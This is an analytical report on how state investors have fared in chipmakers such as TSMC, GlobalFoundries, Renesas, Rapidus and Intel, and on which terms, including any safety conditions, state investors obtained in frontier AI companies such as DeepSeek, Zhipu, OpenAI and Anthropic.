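TSMC started with mostly existing technology. In 1976 a state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA, which also trained the institute's engineers. The institute spent the next decade improving the process, and TSMC began with its pilot plant and many of its staff. Philips also licensed its own technology to TSMC. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments.

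Private investors were reluctant to back TSMC because it planned to make chips only for other companies, at a time when nearly every chip company made its own. Intel and Texas Instruments turned the project down, and some Taiwanese business families joined only after senior officials pressed them. TSMC started well behind the leading chipmakers and caught up over many years by working for demanding foreign customers, including Intel.

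The development fund has since sold most of its shares but still holds about 6.4 percent of TSMC. At 1,000 Taiwan dollars a share, a price TSMC first reached in July 2024, those remaining shares were worth about $50 billion, or about 500 times the original cost of the whole stake. That is a return of about 18 percent a year over 37 years, not counting dividends or the proceeds from shares the fund sold.

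TSMC passes all four tests, although the state took a narrower risk than the result suggests, because the business was untried but the process already worked.

In 1987, the year TSMC was founded, the state-owned group Singapore Technologies founded Chartered Semiconductor, which also became a contract chipmaker with foreign technology and foreign customers. Chartered lost money in most years after 2000, and in 2009 Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, agreed to sell it for about $1.8 billion. Any explanation of TSMC's success also has to account for Chartered's failure to match it.

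### Abu Dhabi and GlobalFoundries

Another government, Abu Dhabi's, bought Chartered. In March 2009 the American chip company AMD, which was short of money, split off its factories as a new company, GlobalFoundries. An Abu Dhabi state investor paid $2.1 billion for a majority stake, with $1.4 billion going to the new company and the rest to AMD. Abu Dhabi then added Chartered to GlobalFoundries, bought out AMD by 2012 and financed a large new plant in New York state. In 2015 GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip factories, which were losing so much money that IBM paid it $1.5 billion to take them.

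In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips. Few customers needed them, and the company would have had to spend billions more to make them in volume. AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC, and GlobalFoundries turned to older processes for cars, phones and radio equipment.

By the time GlobalFoundries went public in October 2021, its owners had put in more than $20 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $25 billion, roughly 1.2 times that investment after twelve years. An ordinary share index would have returned far more. The company made its first large profit in 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage.

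The results on capability are mixed. Abu Dhabi owns a large, modern manufacturer, but one that no longer competes with TSMC at the smallest nodes. The money spent on 7-nanometre development produced little, though stopping the work prevented much larger losses.

Abu Dhabi was a very patient investor in GlobalFoundries, but that was not enough to compete with TSMC. In 2017 and 2018 alone, TSMC spent about as much on plants and equipment as GlobalFoundries' owners had invested over twelve years, and it could fund this from its profits. A long investment horizon helped CXMT survive its early losses, but it doesn't help much against a rival that earns more each year than the state is willing to invest.

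### Japan's closed fund

Unlike the Big Fund, the Innovation Network Corporation of Japan (INCJ) has turned most of its gains into cash. The government and private companies launched it in 2009 as a temporary fund, and it ended operations in March 2025.

By March 2024 INCJ had invested 1,296.3 billion yen, according to its own closing summary (2025). It had sold stakes bought for 989.5 billion yen for 2,249.0 billion, or 2.3 times their cost. The unsold stakes had cost about 307 billion yen. INCJ estimated the total value of its investments at 2,355.7 billion yen. If this total includes the money already recovered, the unsold stakes were worth about 107 billion yen, and all the investments together were worth 1.8 times their cost. The total value exceeds the total cost by about 1,060 billion yen, which fits the final gain of more than a trillion yen ($6.9 billion) reported in Arab News' *Japan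 fund INCJ makes $7 billion investment return at closure* (2025).

INCJ's result is good for a state fund, though perhaps no better than the stock market's. The Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, roughly quadrupled between INCJ's launch and March 2024. The comparison is rough because INCJ invested and returned money at many different dates.

Much of the gain came from one company, Renesas, which makes control chips for cars. It was formed by merging the chip businesses of Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, and was close to collapse after the 2011 earthquake. In September 2013, INCJ paid about 138 billion yen for what Renesas records as 69.15 percent of its shares. The fund began selling in 2017 and sold its last shares in November 2023. During those years, Renesas cut costs and plants, and demand for car chips grew.

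Japan Display, which makes screens, was the largest failure. INCJ combined the small-screen businesses of Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi in 2012 and put in 462 billion yen of equity and loans over 13 years. It recovered 66 percent and lost 154.7 billion yen, according to Laoyaoba. Phone makers were switching to OLED screens, a newer kind, and Chinese manufacturers were selling the older kind for less. Japan Display has not made an annual profit since it went public in 2014. Its shares sold for 900 yen when it went public and for 10 to 20 yen when INCJ left.

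The two investments are unusually similar because the same fund bought control of two merged companies, both with famous Japanese parents, within about 18 months. The companies differed mainly in their markets. Carmakers design a control chip into a model and keep buying it for years, while a phone maker can change its screen supplier with the next phone. INCJ may also have managed one company better than the other, but each company's results depended heavily on its market, which the fund did not control.

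INCJ's record on additionality, meaning results that private investors would not have achieved without it, is weaker than its profits suggest. The American private equity firm KKR tried to buy control of Renesas in 2012, before INCJ's group made a competing offer, so a private owner might have rescued the company and kept the gain. INCJ's investment did keep Renesas in Japanese hands, which was part of its purpose.

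INCJ looks more adventurous by number of deals than by amount of money. About 80 percent of its 144 investments were in young companies, Arab News reports, but Renesas and Japan Display alone took about 600 billion yen. That is nearly half of the total if INCJ's accounts count loans in the same way.

The contrast between the two companies barely shows in official assessments. A review by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) found that INCJ had met all its performance targets. Some other public-private funds missed theirs, according to the review's summary, *官民ファンドの運営に係るガイドラインによる検証報告（第17回）のポイント*.

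### Rapidus

Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3 percent in 1988 to 10 percent in 2019, according to *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光* (吳, 2026). The government's main attempt to reverse this decline is Rapidus, which Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other companies founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido. No company in Japan was making logic chips nearly as advanced. IBM supplies much of the technology.

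Rapidus has received far more public money than TSMC did at its founding. The Japanese government has granted it about 2,354 billion yen for research, 吳 reports, and has invested 250 billion yen in equity. The total, about 2.6 trillion yen according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), is worth $15 billion to $16 billion depending on the exchange rate.

Rapidus had raised 424.95 billion yen of equity after the latest government round in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). Private shareholders therefore supplied about 175 billion yen, or 41 percent of the equity, but only about 6 percent of the equity and research grants combined. The state would thus bear nearly all the cost of a failure.

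The state's share is likely to rise. The industry ministry plans to add 400 billion yen over three years, which would take its equity to 650 billion yen, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). The ministry wants to make commercial banks more willing to lend. As with Chinese banks, any new lending could come from a soft budget constraint rather than confidence in the company.

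Rapidus has made technical progress, but more slowly than planned. In October 2026 its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said preparations for mass production were on schedule. In November the company had working transistors but was reportedly struggling to combine them into working cells of SRAM, the small, fast memory inside a processor (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). It cannot sell a modern processor without them.

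On 3 December Rapidus postponed its most valuable product, chips for AI data centres, until the year that begins in April 2028 or later (Faisal 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). The company attributes the delay to customers who keep asking for more performance, which has slowed work on the design kit, the specifications a designer needs to plan a chip for a particular factory. Standard 2-nanometre chips, meant for cars and robots, should still enter production between October 2027 and March 2028.

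TSMC has been steadily making 2-nanometre chips for Apple since summer 2026, according to Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). If Rapidus keeps to its new schedule, it will be more than a year behind TSMC in standard chips and nearly two years or more behind in AI chips. A gap that small would be remarkable for a new company. But starting production is easier than achieving a good yield, and TSMC will have advanced further by then.

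The larger uncertainty is whether Rapidus can win customers. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company had about 60 potential customers but no firm commitment to buy in volume. *Analysis-Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) quotes an executive at one potential customer who fears that a company that left TSMC for Rapidus could not return if the move failed. An Omdia analyst is more hopeful, because TSMC gives small buyers low priority and they need another supplier.

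Rapidus hopes to go public by about March 2032. A government official told Okasaka and Nussey that the result would not be clear for ten years and that "no one will be able to take responsibility". The same problem arises when Chinese city leaders change posts before a fund's results are known.

### The CIA's investor

In-Q-Tel, which the US Central Intelligence Agency set up in 1999, is nearly the opposite of Rapidus. It is a non-profit company that invests government money in start-ups whose products might be useful to intelligence agencies. It typically invests a few million dollars at most, alongside private venture firms that put in much more. Part of the money usually pays for adapting the product for an agency, which then tries it out.

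Two of In-Q-Tel's early investments became famous. In 2003 it backed the mapping company Keyhole, which Google bought the next year and whose software became Google Earth. In-Q-Tel also put about $2 million into the data analysis company Palantir, which later became one of the world's most valuable software companies.

In-Q-Tel judges itself by whether agencies use the technology it finds, and treats any profit as a by-product. It clearly takes risks, since it backs young companies before they have many customers. How much its investments add is harder to establish, because private investors supply many dollars for each one from In-Q-Tel but might have supplied most of them anyway. Palantir probably benefited more from having the intelligence agencies as early customers than from their money.

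In-Q-Tel's model suits software, where a few million dollars can pay for a product. A leading chip plant costs thousands of times as much, so the firm's record gives little guidance on how to finance one.

### Washington's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government bought 433.3 million new Intel shares, 9.9 percent of the company, for $20.47 each. Washington had already promised the $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip plants, and $3.2 billion from a defence programme called Secure Enclave, according to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025).

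The purchase therefore gave Intel little money it had not expected, but taxpayers now got shares in return. The government also paid less than the market price, and Fortune (2025) put its immediate gain at $1.9 billion. That gain came at the expense of existing shareholders, because the new shares diluted theirs.

The value of the stake has changed a great deal since then. *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (中财网, 2026) and *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) valued it at different times.

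| Date | Value of the stake | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (cost) | $8.9 billion | 1.0 |
| 24 April 2026 | $36 billion | 4.1 |
| 22 June 2026 | $61 billion | 6.9 |
| Late July 2026 | $42 billion | 4.7 |
| 6 November 2026 | $24 billion | 2.7 |

All of these are paper gains. Intel's recovery owes much to demand for AI data centres, which also lifted other chip shares. Most chip shares then fell in the autumn. Nvidia, a private investor, bought Intel shares at $23.28 in a deal that closed in December 2025, and by the following November they were worth about 2.4 times what it paid. The government did well, but only about as well as Nvidia, which paid a little more a few months later.

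The terms give the US government little influence over Intel. It has no board seat or special information rights, and it must vote with the board on most matters, 中财网 reports. A third party holds some of the shares until Intel meets milestones in the defence programme. The government also holds warrants, which give it the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, according to Whale Alert's *U.S. government sitting on ~$26.5B unrealized gain* (2026). It can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories.

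A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department over the government's 10% stake in the company. Court filings suggest officials told Intel the stake was not negotiable, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). If so, the purchase resembled a condition on a subsidy more than an investment both sides had chosen.

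The US government's stake in Intel shows little appetite for risk, since the company was already well known and worth more than $100 billion. The stake's effect on Intel's capability is not yet visible, because a chip process takes years to develop and Intel had begun its current one long before the government invested. The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* calls the gain accidental and notes that the government has announced no plan to sell.

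The Intel deal is the largest of about 30 such deals, worth $26.7 billion in total, with companies including a rare-earth miner and several quantum computing firms. Several departments hold the stakes, and no single public list covers them. Congress set up special oversight for the rescues of the 2008 financial crisis but not for these investments, according to 中财网. Outsiders can easily follow Intel's share price but will have trouble finding out how the smaller stakes have done.

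### Evidence from many countries at once

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) is the best-known study comparing venture-backed firms in many countries. Firms with both government and private venture investors raised more money than firms with only private investors, and much more than firms with only government investors. Firms with mixed funding were also more likely to go public or be acquired.

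Countries and periods with more government venture money also had more venture-backed firms and more money per firm. Brander and colleagues take this as a sign that public money mostly adds to private money. This pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison of firms, because a government may start a venture programme when its technology industry is already growing.

An earlier, 2010 version of the study suggests that the amount of state money matters. Firms did better than those with only private investors when government investors supplied a moderate part of the funding, and worse when they supplied a large part. The poor results came mostly from periods when private venture capital was plentiful. The good results appeared only where the state supported a venture firm without owning it outright.

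This line of research began with a less favourable finding. In *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (2008), Brander, Egan and Hellmann found signs that government-backed investors in Canada crowded out private ones and helped companies less effectively. Canada's main programme worked through tax breaks for individual savers, so other designs may not share its problems.

Another study supports part of the 2015 result. Grilli and Murtinu (2014) found that government venture money on its own had a negligible effect on the sales growth of young technology firms in Europe. Joint investments with private funds raised sales, but only when the private fund led. The study of China's third-tier share market by Xia and colleagues found the same advantage for deals that private funds led.

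Three sets of data from different places show that state money does better as a junior partner. None proves that the state's involvement caused the better results, because selection could again explain the pattern. Brander and colleagues corrected for selection statistically in 2010 and concluded that it did not explain their results, but such corrections rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

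### What the successes had in common

The chip cases can be set side by side on the conditions that people most often credit for success.

| Company | Outside technology | State's share at the start | Other main investors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | RCA, Philips | 48% | Philips, Taiwanese businesses | World leader, enormous gain |
| Chartered | Foreign partners | Majority | Few | Sold after years of losses |
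| GlobalFoundries | AMD, later IBM and Samsung | Majority, then all | AMD until 2012 | Left the frontier, small gain at listing |
| Renesas | Mostly its own | 69% | Japanese manufacturers | Recovered, large gain |
| Japan Display | Mostly its own | 70% | Sony, Toshiba, Hitachi | Lost a third of the money |
| Rapidus | IBM | 59% of equity by 2026 | Japanese companies | Not yet known |
| Intel | Mostly its own | 9.9% | Existing shareholders | Paper gain |

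Outside technology helped TSMC start, but Chartered and GlobalFoundries also had it. Such technology seems close to necessary for a newcomer but far from sufficient. How TSMC used it may have mattered more. TSMC began with an old process and improved it for decades, whereas Rapidus has gone straight to the most advanced node.

Foreign customers test a company more strictly than a government does, because they can stop buying. But every established company in the table exported much of its output, including those that did badly, so exports do not separate the good results from the bad. They may still give an early warning of trouble. When phone makers began to move away from Japan Display's screens, INCJ had better evidence of a problem than any official review could provide.

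TSMC's record and the cross-country studies are consistent with limiting the state to a minority stake, though Renesas and Hefei's memory plant are exceptions. India also keeps the state's share of start-up funds below half and leaves private managers in charge. Japan's finance ministry, 財務省 (2026), reports high returns from these funds but gives no figures. It also suggests that India created another fund in 2025 for long projects with low returns because commercially disciplined funds tend to avoid them.

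Private co-investors help most when they have substantial money at stake and invest by choice. Japan Display had three large industrial shareholders, but they had used the merger to get rid of businesses they no longer wanted. Some of TSMC's Taiwanese investors had joined under pressure. One can therefore learn little from a list of respected shareholders without knowing how much each could lose.

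Investors' willingness to stop comes closest to explaining the size of the losses. GlobalFoundries gave up 7-nanometre chips before they used up the rest of its capital, while INCJ kept supporting Japan Display for 13 years. But a rule of stopping after heavy losses would also have closed CXMT in 2023. It is more useful to distinguish companies that lose money while their products improve, as CXMT did, from those that lose money while their customers leave, as Japan Display did. This difference is much easier to see afterwards than it was at the time.

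### Why a few famous cases cannot settle it

With so few cases, a factor can match the results by luck. Suppose three companies succeeded and three failed, and each had a 50 percent chance of having some factor unrelated to success. The chance that the factor is present in every success and absent from every failure, with at most one exception, is 7 in 64, or about 11 percent. If someone examines five independent factors of this kind, the chance that at least one fits this well is about 44 percent. One persuasive pattern among these companies is therefore weak evidence of why they succeeded or failed.

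The factors also occurred together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. When TSMC started in 1987, it had licensed technology, a foreign partner, an experienced founder, a minority state stake and almost no direct competitors, so there is no way to measure how much the partner, Philips, mattered on its own. When GlobalFoundries entered the same business, TSMC had already been in it for 22 years.

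People also remember these companies because of how they turned out. Discussions of industrial policy often cite TSMC, but few people outside the industry have heard of Vanguard, a memory chip maker that Taiwan launched in 1994 with technology from the same state institute. Vanguard left the memory business within ten years and became a smaller contract manufacturer. A list of famous cases includes the extraordinary successes and the most expensive failures but leaves out most of the ordinary results.

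Judgments of these investments also depend on when they are made. Renesas would have looked like a doubtful rescue in 2014, and Japan Display would have looked like a promising company in the month it went public.

Complete portfolios are better evidence because nobody chose their contents after seeing the results. INCJ's 144 investments would be a useful test if Japan published each one's cost, dates and proceeds, and any offers private investors made at the time. Researchers could then see how the typical investment performed and how often the state invested where no private investor had offered to.

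## State money in companies that build frontier AI

State investors owned shares in many of the leading AI companies by late 2026. Most stakes are small and carry few rights. The publicly known terms cover voting, resale, data centres and local business. None requires a company to test a model for dangers or delay its release.

### DeepSeek's first outside round

DeepSeek long relied on the profits of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2026 it turned to outside investors to pay for computing power and better staff benefits. Before any of them invested, Liang raised his direct stake from 1 to 34 percent, according to Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, so an owner with 34 percent can block a change alone.

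The round closed in June. 叶 (2026), in *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, lists the reported contributions. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and six other private investors 15 billion between them. The National AI Industry Investment Fund (the National AI Fund below) put in about 980 million, less than 2 percent of the total of about 51 billion yuan.

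Ordinary investors bought into a partnership that Liang manages, not into DeepSeek itself. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years, but they receive financial information and can invest first in later rounds. Only the National AI Fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no lock-up, according to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, a Chinese account based on people with knowledge of the deal.

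These terms restrict the investors rather than the founder, the reverse of a redemption clause. DeepSeek could insist on them because far more investors wanted shares than could get them. The state fund is the only investor free to sell early, although one might expect it to be the most patient.

The company registry confirmed the fund's stake in July, listing it as a direct shareholder with about 0.28 percent and the partnership with 8.52 percent, as reported in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). A luggage maker that had invested through another fund disclosed figures that imply a value of 350.88 billion yuan for DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). At that value, 0.28 percent is worth about 980 million yuan, which matches the reported amount.

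The evidence that the fund has voting rights is weaker, because neither DeepSeek nor its investors had confirmed the reported terms. The registry offers some support, since direct shareholders in a Chinese limited company vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles provide otherwise. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) gives Liang 100 percent of the votes, which cannot be exactly right if the fund also votes. In practice, a holder of 0.28 percent cannot decide anything, so the fund would have influence only if it also obtained a board seat or a veto, and nobody has reported either.

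The registry also suggests that outsiders supplied much less than the headline figure. The new shares came to 8.8 percent of the company, worth about 31 billion yuan, which matches the outsiders' contributions alone. None of the new shares appear to correspond to Liang's 20 billion yuan. He may have paid it without receiving shares, or promised to pay it later.

### A second round with more state money

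DeepSeek raised money again within months, this time with a large share from state institutions. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the October round raised nearly $16 billion and that its investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites press reports that the company sought 50 billion yuan, doubled the target and raised about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion. State capital reportedly made up 27 percent.

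DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures, but they are consistent with the company registry. In November DeepSeek added a second investors' partnership as a shareholder, and its registered capital grew by 21.1 percent, which gives the new partnership about 17 percent of the company. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists the share of each of the 31 new partners. CATL reportedly paid about 10 billion yuan for 9.57 percent of the partnership, so one percent cost a little over a billion. The table uses that price to estimate how much each partner with clear links to the state paid.

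| Partner | Share of the partnership | Estimated cost (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Two vehicles of the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| Total | 26.5% | 27.7 |

The total is close to the reported 27 percent. These investors put in about 28 times as much as the National AI Fund did in June and indirectly own 4 to 5 percent of DeepSeek. But Liang controls how the partnership votes, because he holds 99 percent of the company that is its managing partner. The National AI Fund does not appear among the new partners. The new shares diluted its direct stake to about 0.23 percent, so the state itself votes a smaller share of DeepSeek than before, even though it has invested many times more money.

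The investors had little bargaining power. 杨 reports that DeepSeek screened them, gave them little information and rejected nearly all the requests that some of them made through fund managers. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Many who invested wanted to support Chinese AI models, and the industrial companies also hoped to do business with DeepSeek.

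A condition on testing or release would also have conflicted with Liang's plans. He told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else (Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). People close to him say he firmly believes AI should be open source. A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so an investor worried about misuse would have to set conditions before the release.

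More of the terms may soon become public. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, with a prospectus planned for the end of 2026. A prospectus would normally disclose who controls the company and any special rights shareholders hold. It would also show whether Liang, who once said he was in no hurry to list, has promised investors anything in return for waiting.

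### The National AI Industry Investment Fund

The National AI Fund dates from January 2025 and has about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from phase III of the Big Fund. Jiang notes that many people expected the Big Fund to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, perhaps because of this link. Unlike the national venture capital guidance fund, the National AI Fund can buy shares in companies directly.

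Little is known about the portfolio of the 60 billion yuan national AI fund. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, said that the fund had invested in a batch of high-quality projects. He named no companies and gave no amounts, as 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) points out. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports the same briefing. Outsiders therefore have to rely on company records, which in November showed the fund among the new shareholders of Shiyuan Technology, a small company in Shenzhen.

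The DeepSeek stake used 1.6 percent of the fund's capital. The fund could buy about 60 stakes of that size, enough to become a minor shareholder in most of China's leading AI companies without controlling any.

The Chinese state can get a say in a company's decisions by buying a small stake for very little money. In 2021 an affiliate of the China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator helped to set up, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Officials have used such stakes, often called golden shares, mainly to supervise online content. It is not publicly known whether the National AI Fund has a similar right at DeepSeek.

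### Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, took far more money from cities than DeepSeek did before 2026. Chen names both among the companies whose financing histories include the Chinese state. In March 2025 alone, state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments in Zhipu of 1 billion, 500 million and 300 million yuan, and two state groups in Shanghai added another 1 billion that summer. Zhipu and its new shareholders talked about developing AI in each region, which cities usually expect in return for their investment. They announced no conditions on what Zhipu could train or release.

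Zhipu has since listed in Hong Kong and was worth about $95 billion in June 2026, so the cities should have large paper gains. The listing also makes it easier for them to sell their shares than it is for DeepSeek's investors to sell theirs.

Private companies have been more important at Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. Alibaba acquired about 36 percent of it in the financial year that ended in March 2024, and Tencent also invested. Moonshot was valued at $30 billion in June 2026. A city fund or a state-owned company such as China Mobile can invest through an ordinary private fund, so a list of Moonshot's direct shareholders may understate the state's share.

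### Gulf and Singaporean funds

The American laboratories have state shareholders too, mostly from other countries. Abu Dhabi's MGX, which the state investor Mubadala and the technology company G42 founded in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. The Gulf investors in xAI became shareholders in SpaceX when it acquired xAI that month.

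These funds can wait years for returns because they manage national savings and rarely need the cash quickly. GIC judges itself mainly by its return over 20 years. But the funds expect to make money, and they paid the same prices as private investors in the same rounds. A sovereign fund can therefore tolerate a company that loses billions for years, but it has a reason to object if the company gives up revenue permanently.

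The conditions that state investors are known to care about concern where companies build. In May 2025, while MGX was a shareholder in OpenAI, OpenAI and G42 announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI before investing $3 billion in it. Neither announcement made the investment depend on the data centre, but each government got both a stake in the company and a planned data centre.

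Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this kind of pressure in a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025. He expected the prospect of money in later rounds to give Gulf investors some soft power, which they might use to ask for large data centres in their region. He wanted to raise as much as possible without agreeing to such requests, and accepted that the investment would enrich governments he regarded as authoritarian. The memo gives only one side's view and predates the deals, but it is rare evidence of what a laboratory feared its investors would want. Those fears did not include requests for slower or more careful development.

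In one Gulf deal, a private American investor set conditions on how a state-linked company develops AI. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on the secure and responsible development and use of AI, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The American government's main worry was that American technology would reach China. The deal shows that shareholders can negotiate such terms when the company needs something they control, in this case advanced chips and cloud services.

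### Britain and France

The United Kingdom's Sovereign AI unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies, partly by investing in them and giving them access to public computing power. At 2026 exchange rates that is about 4.5 billion yuan, less than half of what Tencent alone put into DeepSeek's first round. The unit can help young companies, but its budget is too small to finance a frontier laboratory.

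Britain assigns ownership and testing to separate bodies in the same ministry. The AI Security Institute tests models from companies in which the investment unit holds no stake, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute cannot block a release.

France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has bought shares in the model developer Mistral alongside private investors, who supplied most of the money. French officials present the investment as support for a European alternative to American and Chinese models, a goal that concerns growth and independence rather than safety.

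### The American debate

The US government considered taking stakes in American frontier AI labs in 2026, after it had become a shareholder in Intel. Investing in AI's *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* explains the idea and the arguments for and against it. Because it is a newsletter whose author credits Google's Gemini model with help on the analysis, it is useful for the arguments but weak evidence of what officials planned.

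The companies would give the government shares in exchange for things that only it can provide, such as federal land for data centres, faster energy permits, access to the electricity grid and the security clearances needed for defence contracts. A new "Public Wealth Fund" might hold the shares. As a passive owner, the government would share in the returns but not direct operations.

Supporters argue that taxpayers already pay for part of the AI boom, through research grants, power infrastructure and defence contracts, and should share in the profits. They point to Norway and Alaska, which saved their oil income for the public. They also argue that shared ownership would align the laboratories with national security, for example by giving both the state and the laboratories a reason to protect model weights from theft. *Investing in AI* calls a tenfold gain over a decade conservative. For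 a laboratory already worth several hundred billion dollars, that would mean reaching several trillion, which is possible but not a cautious assumption.

The main objection is that owning part of a company gives the government a financial reason to regulate it leniently. Suppose the government owns 10 percent of a laboratory worth $500 billion, and officials are considering a safety evaluation that would delay a new model and cut the company's value by 5 percent. They would know that the delay would cost the Treasury $2.5 billion. The same conflict of interest would arise in a competition or privacy case.

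A stake in one laboratory gives the government a reason to care which laboratory wins. A reader of the newsletter replied that governments already own a percentage of future revenue through taxes. This is partly right, because the federal government takes 21 percent of corporate profits, more than a 10 percent shareholder would receive. But the tax applies to every company. If a safety rule moves customers from one laboratory to another, the government loses little revenue because it taxes both.

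Critics also worry that new companies would have to compete with rivals that get preferential access to land, power and contracts. Evidence from Chinese guidance funds partly supports this worry, since Zhang found that new firms became rarer in industries the state had not favoured. Supporters could answer that start-ups already have little chance of matching the leading laboratories' spending.

Under the plan, the public would get money rather than control. A passive fund sets no conditions on testing, and the Intel deal, in which the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters, also suggests that it would have little control. The land, permits and grid connections would give Washington more bargaining power than the shares, because it could demand safety tests in return for them without owning any shares.

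Delaware and California have shown that a government can obtain terms on the release of AI models without owning shares in the developer. Neither state had invested in OpenAI, but the company needed the agreement of both attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025. As part of the settlement, OpenAI confirmed that a safety committee under its non-profit parent could stop the release of a model.

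### What the investors asked for

The table lists the publicly known terms. An investor may have private agreements or raise safety informally, and the last column does not rule out either.

| State investor | Company | Known terms or related deals | Known safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Fund | DeepSeek | Direct shares, reportedly with votes and no lock-up | None |
| China Mobile, China Telecom and others | DeepSeek | Held through a partnership the founder controls | None |
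| Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Shanghai | Zhipu | Support for the regional AI industry | None |
| MGX | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI | None |
| Humain | xAI | Data centre in Saudi Arabia | None |
| GIC | Anthropic | Financial investment | None |
| Bpifrance | Mistral | Minority stake beside private investors | None |

Private investors did not generally demand safety conditions either, so state investors were not unusual in this. The lack of such demands does not prove that state investors were indifferent to safety. A government that regulates a company can set rules directly, as China does, and has little need to write them into a share purchase. The Gulf and Singaporean funds have no such power over American companies, so shareholder terms would be one of their few tools if they wanted more caution.

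### Safety practices by ownership

If state money affected how careful laboratories are, the difference might show in what they publish about safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their risk assessments, safety plans and governance, among other things. Its December 2025 index uses a scale on which 4 is an A. The table also shows whether a state investor had bought shares directly in each company by then, excluding shares that sovereign funds buy on the stock market.

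| Company | Score | Grade | State investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ | Qatar, Singapore |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ | Abu Dhabi |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C | None |
| xAI | 1.17 | D | Qatar, Abu Dhabi, Oman |
| Zhipu | 1.12 | D | Chinese cities |
| Meta | 1.10 | D | None |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D | None at the time |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | D− | None |

The four companies with state investors had an average safety score of 1.82, and the four without averaged 1.30. This difference does not show that state money improves safety. Sovereign funds bought into Anthropic and OpenAI after both had become leaders and published safety plans. Qatar owned shares in the company with the highest score and in xAI, which scored less than half as much, so its investment cannot explain either score.

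Country makes a larger difference. The five American companies averaged 1.87 and the three Chinese ones 1.04, though two of the American companies, Meta and xAI, scored about the same as the Chinese ones. Zhipu, which has the most state money of the three Chinese companies, scored a tenth of a point higher than the other two, but a gap that small means little when people assign the grades.

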